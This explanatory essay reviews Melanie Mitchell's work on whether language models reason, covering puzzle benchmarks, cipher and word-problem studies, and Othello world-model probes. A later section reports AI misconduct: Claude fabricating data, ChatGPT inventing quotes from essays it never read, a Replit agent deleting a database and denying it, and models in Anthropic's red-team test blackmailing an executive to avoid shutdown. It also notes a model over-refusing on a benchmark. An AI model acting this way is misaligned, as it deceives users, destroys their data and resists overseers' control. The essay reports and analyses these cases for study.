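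A program judges whether each pair follows the intended rule. But a few examples often fit more than one rule, and Beger and colleagues warn that a pair their program rejects may follow another reasonable one. Models had the most trouble rejecting wrong pairs that were mistakes people had made, or that the puzzle's creator had designed to look like such mistakes. On P-ARC, models accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs, some of which may well have been sensible answers to a different reading of the puzzle.

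Finally, Claude's result on all five uses fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when the group turned off its thinking, so a higher effort setting might have raised the other models' results. OpenAI and Anthropic had also released stronger models by the time the paper came out in September 2026.

### ConceptARC at Scale: ten new grids per puzzle

*ConceptARC at Scale*, posted in November 2026 by Philipp Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, looks for partly right rules. It relies on the fact that a rule that happens to work on one new grid is less likely to work on ten. Mondorf is at LMU Munich, and his co-authors include Beger and Yi from Mitchell's group.

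Mitchell's group made the original puzzles by hand, but Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as "recolour whatever is inside the box". They used it to make 100 puzzles for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts, with three examples and ten new grids per puzzle. People then checked all 1,600 puzzles and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator, asked which concept each puzzle was about, named the intended one 96.75% of the time, which is some evidence that these puzzles represent the concepts they were meant to.

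They tested only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so that others could repeat the work. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, ahead of Gemma-4-31B with 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%. Qwen scored 83% on finding centres but only 36% on same and different. It got at least one of the ten grids right for 93% of the puzzles, and all ten for 23%. For the remaining 70% or so, it got some grids right and others wrong. A benchmark with a single test grid would have scored each of those puzzles as a success or a failure more or less by luck.

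These could be partial rules or slips in copying out a grid. Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models to state their rules, so their results can't distinguish the two. They also trained a very small network, with about 18 million parameters, from scratch on the puzzles' examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so for 58%, more than any of the large models. Mitchell and Krakauer thought people were good at learning from very few examples, but Mondorf and colleagues report no scores for people on these puzzles.

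The language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new set. Some of that difference may come from contamination, because the original has been public since 2023, but some of the new puzzles are probably harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, solvers usually have to draw the count as stripes over the input grid, whereas in the original they drew a separate bar.

It is unknown whether the gap between models' and people's stated rules has closed. Neither PotARCin nor ConceptARC at Scale repeated the 2025 comparison of those rules, and no published study seems to have done so with the strongest models of late 2026.

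Mondorf and colleagues also looked for abstractions inside the models. They recorded Qwen's internal activity after it had read a puzzle's three examples, then measured how often two puzzles with the same label produced more similar activity than two with different labels. Chance would give 50%. Deep in the network, the figure was 73% when the label was an action, such as moving or removing an object, and 65% when it was a concept. The result for actions barely changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike.

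On this evidence, the model groups puzzles mainly by what the solver has to do, and less by ideas like inside and outside. This is still a kind of abstraction, since the same action turns up in puzzles that look different. People might group the puzzles the same way, but nobody has asked them to sort the same 1,600. Mondorf and colleagues say they have not shown that the model relies on this grouping when it solves a puzzle. They suggest testing this by pushing the model's activity for one puzzle towards the cluster for another action and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

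## World models and chains of reasoning: evidence from other laboratories

In her newsletter, Mitchell also reviews other laboratories' experiments for general readers. In *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up* (October 2024), she discussed three papers in which researchers altered problems that language models normally solve. In two February 2025 posts, she asked whether a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence can build a model of the world behind the sequence.

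In an earlier post, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, she had defined reasoning as covering deduction, analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems, and said that it normally requires abstraction. For example, someone who can reason about addition can do any sum, not only 23 + 37, and can quickly learn to add in another number base. A model that has memorised solution patterns should do well on problems similar to its training data and badly on those that are less similar.

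### Reversed sentences and ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), one of Mitchell's favourite papers on language models, Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues asked whether training on next-word prediction affects how models do tasks that have nothing to do with prediction. One task was to reverse a list of words. The list "time. the of climate political the by influenced was decision This" becomes an ordinary sentence when reversed, while another list in the study becomes nonsense. Reversing either takes the same steps, but GPT-4 got 97% of the lists right when the answer was a likely piece of text and 53% when it was an unlikely one.

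McCoy and colleagues found the same effect with shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW. The GPT models decoded messages better when the original text was probable. They also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, apparently because 13 appears far more often in training data, since people on internet forums use it to hide puzzle solutions.

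A preference for likely text is often sensible. Someone who decodes a message and gets "stey" will probably correct it to "stay". This preference causes errors only when the message really is unlikely, and the experiment deliberately included such messages.

Mitchell's second paper discusses chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model a worked example before setting a new problem. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked three models to decode seven-letter strings at every alphabet shift from 1 to 25. The strings ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". With no worked steps, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter per line, it averaged 32%.

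That average understates how much GPT-4 could do, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. If each letter in a seven-letter word had an independent 85% chance of being right, about 32% of the words would be right (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32).

Prabhakar and colleagues set out four ways a model might be solving the ciphers, each of which predicts a different pattern of errors:

- Symbolic reasoning, which applies an exact rule, should always be right.
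- Noisy reasoning, which applies the rule with some chance of a slip at each step, should get worse as the number of steps grows.
- Memorisation should do best on the shifts that are common in the training data.
- Probabilistic reasoning should do best when the answer is a likely string.

The results showed signs of all except the exact rule. Accuracy fell as the shift grew, then rose again towards 25, because a shift of *k* can be undone by moving each letter either *k* places back or 26 − *k* places forward, whichever takes fewer steps. A shift of 13 needs the most steps, yet accuracy jumped there. GPT-4's accuracy also rose from 26% on the least likely answers to 70% on the most likely.

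GPT-4 could do the arithmetic, since it was nearly perfect when the researchers turned the same task into sequences of numbers. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models use a mixture of memorisation and a noisy form of genuine reasoning. Mitchell reported this fairly, and added that she would like to see similar studies of other tasks.

OpenAI had meanwhile released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of their earlier tests. It was far better than older models at rare versions of common tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, against 100% for the first letter. Training the model to reason had reduced the effect of an answer's probability but had not removed it. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers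 to 92% for the most likely.

### Oliver's kiwis

The third paper Mitchell cites, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), has been the most widely discussed. The team, mostly from Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM-8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples first.

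They also wrote versions containing a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Mitchell used one in The Yale Review in 2026: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

One problem asks for the total of 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, where five of the 88 picked on Sunday are small. The small ones still count, so the answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted five and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, and prices were 10% lower last year. He should pay $291 now, but o1-preview applied the 10% reduction and answered $261.90.

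The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. The questions in the third column have two further conditions that affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills, so some drop in accuracy is to be expected.

| | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
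| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the best models. Mitchell wrote that accuracy fell in every case, but o1-mini did slightly better on the new versions than on the originals. The irrelevant statement lowered every model's accuracy. In some tests, Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed the models eight solved versions of the same question without the extra statement, but the statement still misled most of them.

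They concluded that language models match patterns of reasoning from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Mitchell wrote that sceptics embraced the paper as proof that "the emperor has no clothes", while others thought better prompts would fix the errors. She replied to the second group that when models passed the original test without special prompts, many people called it proof of reasoning and did not ask for robustness tests.

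The evidence for the two kinds of change is very unequal. The drop on new names and numbers is doubtful for many models. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the 100 originals as exact, though chance affects that score too. They acknowledge that their result is not significant under another group's statistical test, which allows for this. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models and found a significant change in only eight.

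They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which they measured by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question. The kiwi problem scores log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, and would score 5.4 if Oliver picked 440 and 580. After they allowed for this, half the remaining cases were no longer statistically significant, so some models may have struggled with the larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the questions with irrelevant statements, where GPT-4o's fall of 32 points is too large to be explained by chance or larger numbers.

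It is harder to say whether the fall shows a failure to understand, because Mirzadeh and colleagues tested no people. Readers normally assume that a fact in a question is there for a reason. One of the problems asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful person might well wonder whether the donation affects the answer. Mitchell guessed that such changes would mislead many people too, but thought people could overcome the mistake by deliberating. Reasoning models now do something similar in their extra steps, which seems to have helped, as o1-preview lost 19 points and GPT-4o lost 32.

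### Newer models on altered problems

In June 2026, Mitchell retold the kiwi problem as evidence of failures that have not gone away. By then, the newest model in the Apple study was 21 months old. She dates the finding to 2025, when the final version of the paper appeared. More recent studies only partly support her claim.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) produced 4,473 variants of the same 100 questions, using changes such as paraphrases, misspellings and irrelevant sentences at five levels of severity. She counted a model as having collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered questions. By that rule, GPT-4o collapsed on Apple's irrelevant statements and o1-preview narrowly did not. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, coped well with changes of wording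 and format. Gemini also ignored irrelevant material that misled the older GPT-4o-mini. But not all of Golsefid's distracting sentences took the form of Apple's, in which the extra fact seems to call for another calculation.

All four of the models she tested did badly in two conditions. In one, she added conflicting commands such as "ignore" or "override" to the question. A model that obeys them may be doing what its makers trained it to do, so its errors there are weak evidence about its arithmetic. In the other, the question had an impossible premise, such as (to invent an example) a boy who picks 44 kiwis and eats 60 of them. The models tended to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. That is more relevant to Mitchell's doubts, because someone who pictures the kiwis will notice that there are not enough of them.

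Results on harder problems are similarly mixed. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov and colleagues applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while open-weight models lost much more, and some fell to zero on certain transformations. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, which is not evidence about its mathematical ability. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models still lose accuracy on altered olympiad-style problems, some of them with irrelevant information added. It presents these cases as examples of the drops its method can produce, so they do not show how common such drops are.

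None of these studies tests a 2026 flagship model on Apple's irrelevant statements. *DIMSUM* (2025) returned to the kiwi problem and reports that o1-mini still failed, while even the old Llama 2 13B solved it when given an outline of how the sentences relate. But the outline labels the remark about small kiwis as background, which is most of what the solver has to notice. The evidence suggests that the leading models have become much less sensitive to rewording but, like their predecessors, can still rely too readily on what a problem states.

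### What the written steps record

Mitchell's column "Artificial intelligence learns to reason" appeared in *Science* on 20 March 2025. Her newsletter post about it the next day is titled "AI learns to reason (or does it?)" (listed in the archive). Scores cannot remove that doubt, because a reasoning model gets more answers right by writing out steps that look like a person's working, but the steps need not describe the process that produced the answer.

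Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it describes the process that produced the model's answer. The cipher experiments are useful here because the steps are simple. Each line of the worked example gives a coded letter and the letter it stands for, such as "f -> s".

The lines clearly contribute to the answer, because GPT-4's score rose from almost nothing to 32% when it wrote them. Each letter it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest, so "stay" becomes a likely answer once it has written "s", "t", "a" and "y". McCoy and colleagues also found that o1 generally wrote longer chains for ciphers with unlikely answers, which suggests that it used the extra steps where the problem required them.

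But the lines are an incomplete account of what happened. They present every letter as the result of counting along the alphabet, and leave out whether the finished word is common and whether the shift is a popular one, both of which affected whether GPT-4 got the answer right. For example, "shrines" was easier for it than "xcbrouw". Prabhakar and colleagues also found that the method could work when the steps in the prompt's example were invalid, provided the model's own output made the right answer more probable.

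People's written working is incomplete too. A pupil who writes 7 × 8 = 56 does not record that she remembered it. Her working is still good evidence of how she solved the problem, because she usually cannot get the later lines right without the earlier ones. A tester can check whether the same is true of a model by changing one line of its chain and letting it continue. If the final answer changes to match, the model was using that line; otherwise the answer probably came from somewhere else. The test would not reveal influences the chain leaves out, such as how common the shift is.

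Outsiders could not run the test on o1, because OpenAI showed them only how long the hidden chain was. Other evidence, such as the close match between o3's stated rules for grid puzzles and its finished grids, is indirect. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* still described the science as "far from settled". Mitchell's doubt about what the steps can prove is reasonable. But a chain can be an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer and still lead to correct answers on new problems, which is most of what her definition of reasoning requires.

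### Reading a board position out of a network

If researchers cannot trust a model's account of itself, they can look inside the model instead. Mitchell's February 2025 posts are about researchers who did this to search for a world model.

The term has no agreed definition. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell collects several and picks out what they share. A world model is inside the system, it captures causes in a compressed form, and the system can use it without too much effort. She then borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. His example is the solar system:

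- A look-up table holds fixed answers to fixed questions.
- A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where the planets will be tomorrow.
- An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows their positions at other times.
- A simulator that includes gravity can say how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier.

Mitchell places the word relations that language models learn at about the level of a map, and considers their ability to track who is doing what in a story more like an orrery. She knew of little evidence that the models have anything like a simulator.

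The best-known evidence for a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white tiles on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's tiles between two of the player's own, and the trapped tiles change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, OthelloGPT, on 20 million sequences of legal moves from simulated games. It received only labels such as E3, D3 and C5, with no information about the board, colours or rules. According to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, the network made an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before.

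Li's team used probes to find out whether OthelloGPT was keeping track of the board. A probe is a small, separate program trained to extract a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. Mitchell (2025) explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the researchers ran many partial games through OthelloGPT and recorded its internal activity. They trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty, then tested the probes on new games.

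Linear probes, which only add up the numbers with fixed weights, did badly. More powerful nonlinear probes were right about 98% of the time. Chris Olah of Anthropic and Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, were impressed, but Mitchell was not. The moves so far completely determine the board, so a powerful enough probe might have worked out the position itself from a record of the moves, even if OthelloGPT never had.

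Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and his collaborators then made a small change, training the probes to identify whether a tile belonged to the player who had just moved ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes were now right 99.5% of the time.

A simplified case shows why the labels mattered so much. Suppose the network stores a number *x*, which is 1 if the tile is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number *t*, which is 1 if Black moved last and −1 if White did. A linear probe for colour calculates *ax* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black tiles and negative for white ones.

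| Last to move | Tile is | Colour | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black | *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 |
| White | yours | black | −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0 |
| Black | yours | white | −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0 |
| White | mine | white | *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 |

Adding the first two rows gives 2*c* > 0, and adding the last two gives 2*c* < 0, so no such probe exists. A probe for "mine" or "yours" needs only *x*. The network seems to have stored the board from the player's point of view, which would explain why Li's linear probes for black and white did poorly.

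Nanda's team also showed that the network used this information. When they changed the activity that encoded the board so that a tile was represented as the other player's, OthelloGPT's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Li's team had done a similar experiment. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried to disprove Nanda's claims and failed, and that the paper made her rethink her position.

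### A board or a bag of rules

In mid-2024, a group of students in a training programme that Nanda created studied how OthelloGPT worked out the board position. They reported that it combined many rules, each about a few squares, rather than using a single procedure to update the board. One unit in the network roughly followed this rule: if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

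That rule is often right, but it fails in some positions. If D4 is empty, for example, a tile on A4 can trap nothing along that row, and D4 stays empty. Other rules have to outweigh it in such cases. The students conjectured that OthelloGPT adds up large numbers of such rules, and titled their post "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag Of Heuristics".

Mitchell thinks that, if the students are right, OthelloGPT is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery. It predicts well, but its knowledge is neither compact nor easy to adapt, for instance to a ten-by-ten board. She noted that, as far as she knew, the students' report had not been peer-reviewed. She also mentions studies that found similar collections of rules behind models' imperfect arithmetic and route planning, and suggests that people use both such rules and more general models. In her view, small memories and limited energy force people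 to form the more general models, and machines might need similar constraints.

The ten-by-ten board is a good test in principle, but it would have to be fair. To OthelloGPT, E3 is an arbitrary label, and nothing in its training indicates that a new label, I3, belongs beside H3. A person who had seen only lists of labels could not work this out either. It would be fairer to train OthelloGPT on some games from the larger board and see whether it learned faster than a new network.

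A 2025 study by Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard has strengthened the case that models trained on Othello moves represent the board. The Decoder's *New Othello experiment supports the world model hypothesis for large language models* reports that these models learn where squares such as C3 are and how they relate to others. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence than earlier studies had offered. Their finding does not obviously contradict the students', because a rule about A4, B4, C4 and D4 also encodes the fact that those squares lie in a row.

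People who accept all these findings still draw different conclusions. In *Does AI understand the world*, Ng calls OthelloGPT a "compelling demonstration" that language models build world models. He says there is no agreed scientific test of understanding, but is comfortable saying that the models understand the world to some extent. Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models was still lacking. Her position is safer, because OthelloGPT is a small network that was trained on millions of games with the same few rules, whereas a language model's training text describes countless situations, mostly only a few times each. However, the Othello work refutes the general argument that a system trained only to predict the next item *cannot* represent what the items are about.

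### What probes can and cannot show

A successful linear probe shows that a network's activity encodes a fact in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can find out whether it does by altering the activity, as Nanda's team did. A failed probe proves very little, since Li's linear probes failed on a network that did encode the board.

High accuracy on single squares can also make a model of the board look more complete than it is. If a probe is right 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 squares right on only about 73% of boards (0.995⁶⁴). Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make the true figure higher. OthelloGPT can also play legally with an inaccurate model of the board, because it needs to find only one legal move.

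A test of a whole world model has to check whether its parts fit together, and navigation is a convenient case. Suppose a network has learned from lists of journeys in a small town where the roads A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A form a square. It always gets from A to C by going through B. It could do this with a map of the town or by memorizing that one route. Closing the road between B and C would distinguish the two, because a network with a map should then go through D, provided it has seen the roads C–D and D–A in other journeys.

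A tester can also bring the network to the same junction by two different routes. The same roads lead out of the junction either way, so the network's next moves should be legal in both cases, and it should treat the junction as one place. Othello allows the same check, since different orders of play can produce the same position with the same player to move. These tests need no access to the network's internals, and they can expose contradictions that a probe for one square at a time would miss. They cannot show how the network stores information, so they work best alongside probes.

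So far, the evidence from inside large language models covers only fragments of a world model. Researchers could read the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and change the model's answers by altering it, as they could with the Othello board. But the pattern represents a single object, whereas an Othello position is a whole state that changes with every move. Mitchell's doubt concerns something more advanced, a model of causes that a system can apply to new situations. To find one, researchers would have to identify the variables for, say, the kiwis in Oliver's basket, change their number inside the network, and check that every later answer about the basket changed accordingly.

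## How chatbots behave in use, and whether to call them minds

People who use a chatbot at work cannot probe its internals, so they have only its answers and whatever it writes when asked to explain them. Mitchell's last column for *Science*, *Why AI chatbots lie to us* (July 2025), begins with a colleague who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to collect data from a website. Claude wrote a program and delivered a neatly formatted table, which the colleague immediately recognised as fabricated. When he asked about it, he got a long apology explaining that the website did not provide the data, so Claude had generated "fictional participant data" instead.

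In a transcript that many people shared online, a writer asked ChatGPT which of her essays to send to a literary agent and gave it a link to each. It praised every essay in terms that would have suited almost any of them. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it said it was reading every word and quoted lines that it said had stood out, none of which was in the essays. When she challenged it again, it said it could not open them.

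Mitchell points out that people know only about the chatbot fabrications that somebody has caught. Those already include false references, book descriptions and legal cases that appeared in newspapers, academic papers, court rulings and a White House report. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) blames the companies for putting speed and scale first, but adds that some researchers think nobody will ever fix the problem completely.

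A program that acts for its user can do more damage than one that only gives a false reference. *Would AI Lie to You?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a coding agent from the company Replit erased a live database during a test project and then denied it, and that the company's chief executive apologised. Cases like these don't show how common such behaviour is. *Why AI lies, cheats and steals* (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research body with government backing, found a fivefold increase in AI misbehaviour over six months. Some of that increase may be due to more people using the systems.

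### Blackmail in a staged test

Companies also employ testers to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. In the test that Mitchell describes at length, Anthropic's testers told a model to act as "Alex", an AI system at an invented company. Alex read all the employees' email and could send its own, and its goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. The testers then supplied made-up emails. Some said that the company planned to shut Alex down and replace it with a system better suited to the company's new global outlook. Others revealed that the chief executive was having an affair and feared for his marriage if it came out.

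Mitchell reports that the reasoning models threatened the executive in almost all the tests. One model's chain of thought listed the conflict between its goal and the new board's goal, the threat of a shutdown, and the evidence of the affair. The model then sent him an email, signed Alex, hinting that it had information that could seriously harm the company and him personally. In other invented scenarios, models lied, cheated, and chose to let people die to avoid a shutdown.

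Mitchell thinks role play combined with training on human approval explains all this more simply than motives do. She finds it hard to believe that the models have the beliefs, desires and sense of self needed for Claude to have wanted to please her colleague, or for Alex to have been afraid of being shut down.

### Playing a part

A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing learns what different kinds of people say in different situations, and the user's prompt indicates which situation applies. Anthropic advises customers who want financial analysis to tell Claude that it is the chief financial officer of a fast-growing software company, because this improves the results. Mitchell suggests that this instruction may direct the model to the relevant part of what it has learned.

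Alex's instructions assigned a role in the same way. They described an AI with a mission, a threat to its existence and a means of blackmail, and in science fiction an AI in that position usually turns on people. A reasoning model also writes out thoughts that such a character might plausibly have. Anthropic's testers saw a related weakness in their scenario. They had packed a lot of important information into a short prompt, and a model may use the affair just because the prompt mentions it. They compared this problem to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on the wall in a play must eventually go off.

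Ordinary conversations can also give a chatbot a role. In One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You in Three Simple Steps*, a user claims to have stolen a penguin, and the chatbot becomes either a supportive friend or a stern moralist who wants the user to turn themselves in, depending on how the user steers the conversation.

The role-play explanation can be tested. If the models threaten the executive because the story calls for it, they should do so less often when testers bury the affair among hundreds of dull emails, or when the company plans to shut down some other program. Mitchell's column describes no such comparison. Without one, role play is plausible and fits the results, but other explanations remain possible.

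### Pleasing the user

Role play is a less natural explanation of the invented table, because nobody had asked Claude to play a character. Mitchell relies more on human feedback to explain it. The workers who choose between replies seem to prefer polite, encouraging ones that agree with their own opinions, so models learn to flatter, go along with mistaken views and apologise too much. Models may also learn to make something up when the honest answer would disappoint.

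Training can favour fabricated data even if nobody likes it. Suppose a worker compares an invented table with a reply admitting that the data are unavailable. She checks the website one time in four and always rejects the table when she does. Otherwise, she picks the table 80% of the time because it looks more helpful. She therefore picks the table in 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, of the comparisons, and training favours it.

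The admissions come from the same training. By the time ChatGPT said that it had not read the essays, the writer's questions had made it obvious which answer she expected. Its admission fits the facts, but it is hardly better evidence of what the program had done than the earlier assurance.

Mitchell's headline uses the word "lie", although her explanation leaves out the intention that lying normally involves. The programmer Simon Willison defends the word in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*. He agrees that the models have no intent, but thinks a clear warning is worth the inaccuracy. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for "bullshit" instead, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. That is closer to Mitchell's account of the invented table, though "lie" is probably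 better at making people check.

### Christopher Summerfield's case for minds

Mitchell discussed the vocabulary of AI in her November 2024 *Science* column, "The metaphors of artificial intelligence". Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University, summarises it in *AI … Minding Our Language*. Mitchell uses the term "AI-as-mind" for metaphors that describe programs in terms of brains and thinking, such as "neural network", "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" itself. She argues that the more literally people take these metaphors, the more comfortable they are with giving software human rights and responsibilities.

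In The Yale Review, Mitchell calls the name "artificial intelligence" the field's "original sin". John McCarthy pushed for it in the 1950s, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted "complex information processing". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, considers the phrase to have been a marketing term from the start. McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would cover several different problems, appeal to a funder and distance them from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

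Mitchell discussed seven metaphors for AI on the podcast Many Minds (2026), among them parrots, blurry JPEG images, crowds, aliens and mirrors. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) advises readers to be skeptical of all such metaphors, because nobody understands AI well enough to predict what it will do from what it resembles.

The cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield thinks "mind" is the right word. Mitchell reviewed his book *These Strange New Minds* in the *Times Literary Supplement* (2025) and quotes him at length. Summerfield argues that there are two routes to meaning. People can learn from language that "spider" goes with "web", and they can also see a spider sitting in one. A model trained only on text has only the first route, so its thinking must differ greatly from ours. But he sees no reason to discount meaning learned that way,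 and he holds that each major model knows far more than any living person.

Summerfield also proposes a "Duck Test". If something behaves like a duck, we should assume it probably is one, and not invent obscure arguments to explain its behaviour. He writes that anyone who denies that language models think at all needs a new and convoluted definition of thinking. This is a strong argument, because people also rely on behaviour to judge that a stranger or a dog has a mind. He thinks the models' minds are unlike ours, "but they are minds, of sorts, nonetheless".

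Mitchell agrees that language models have captured something of the meaning of language. They learn patterns of word use on a vast scale, for example, that "bill" probably means one thing near "bird" and "beak" and another near "plumber" and "cost". But she objects to the Duck Test because of the Eliza effect, people's readiness to see a mind in anything that talks fluently.

She also thinks Summerfield treats two separate disputes as one. He calls people "exceptionalists" if they believe machines could never think. Mitchell argues that someone can accept that a machine might think one day and still doubt that today's language models do. She says the models arguably lack a sense of self, motivations, memories of their own experiences, feelings and any drive to survive. In her own columns, she writes that a chatbot "cheerfully agreed" and "apologized profusely", which suggests how hard it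 is to describe these systems without words that imply a mind.

Her distinction between the two disputes is right. The list of missing attributes is less decisive, because not all of them seem necessary for thinking. People with severe amnesia have few memories of their own experiences but can still work through a problem. The controlled experiments in Mitchell's other work are a better answer to Summerfield, because they repeat the Duck Test under conditions where an imitation might fail.

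### Libraries, prices and electricity

Mitchell also argues in the review that nobody would say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any living person. The comparison comes from a view of AI that does not treat models as minds. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models are mainly a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search are. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's replies, though she seems to be dealing with a single assistant.

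The obvious objection to Mitchell's comparison with a library is that a library cannot answer a question or write a letter. Farrell and colleagues therefore also compare large models with markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses a great deal of information about supply and demand, so a baker can respond to expensive flour without knowing what happened to the harvest. A language model condenses an enormous body of text, and people can use the result for tasks such as turning ornate prose into plain language.

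Condensing loses detail, so Farrell and colleagues expect the models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The cipher experiments by McCoy and his colleagues fit this expectation, though the ARC-AGI-3 games fit it less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote that intelligent agents act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence accumulates and design new goals, and that AI systems were very far from doing this. The games require a player to do most of these things on a very small scale, and several systems could do so by late 2026.

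Farrell and Shalizi nonetheless repeated in May 2026 that it is a category error to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they point out that people have long treated nations, bureaucracies and markets as if they had intentions. This makes it likely that people would treat chatbots the same way, but it can't show that doing so is a mistake.

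Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised GPT-4's exam results, compare AI with electricity. They write that to view AI as "normal" technology "is not to understate its impact" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Mitchell mentions this idea in The Yale Review as though it followed from the cultural view, which is Farrell and colleagues' account of what a language model is. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe how AI of any kind comes to affect society, and their account could be true even if the models had minds.

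*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, explains that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that deployment takes time. Companies must turn a model into a product, users must learn how to work with it, and organisations and laws must adapt. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. So a sudden jump in test scores would not refute this view, nor would a disappointing new model support it.

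Critics think this misses what matters. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Their claim about safety is easier to check against evidence. They write that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In 2026 companies disclosed unauthorised actions by their own agents, and in August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of one case. Control may still be achievable, but it was evidently harder than some companies expected, even though they had every reason to get it right.

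### What follows from the choice of word

Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that metaphors influence how people use, study and regulate AI. Giving models IQ tests, for example, seems natural if a model is a kind of person but odd if it is a kind of library. She adds that the person metaphor also encourages researchers to give models personality tests and to use them as stand-ins for people in psychological experiments. But her own six principles for testing AI come from research on babies and animals, and testing whether a reworded question misleads a model makes more sense if the model is compared to a mind than to a library. The comparison with minds has evidently been useful to her as well, as long as testers treat it as a hypothesis.

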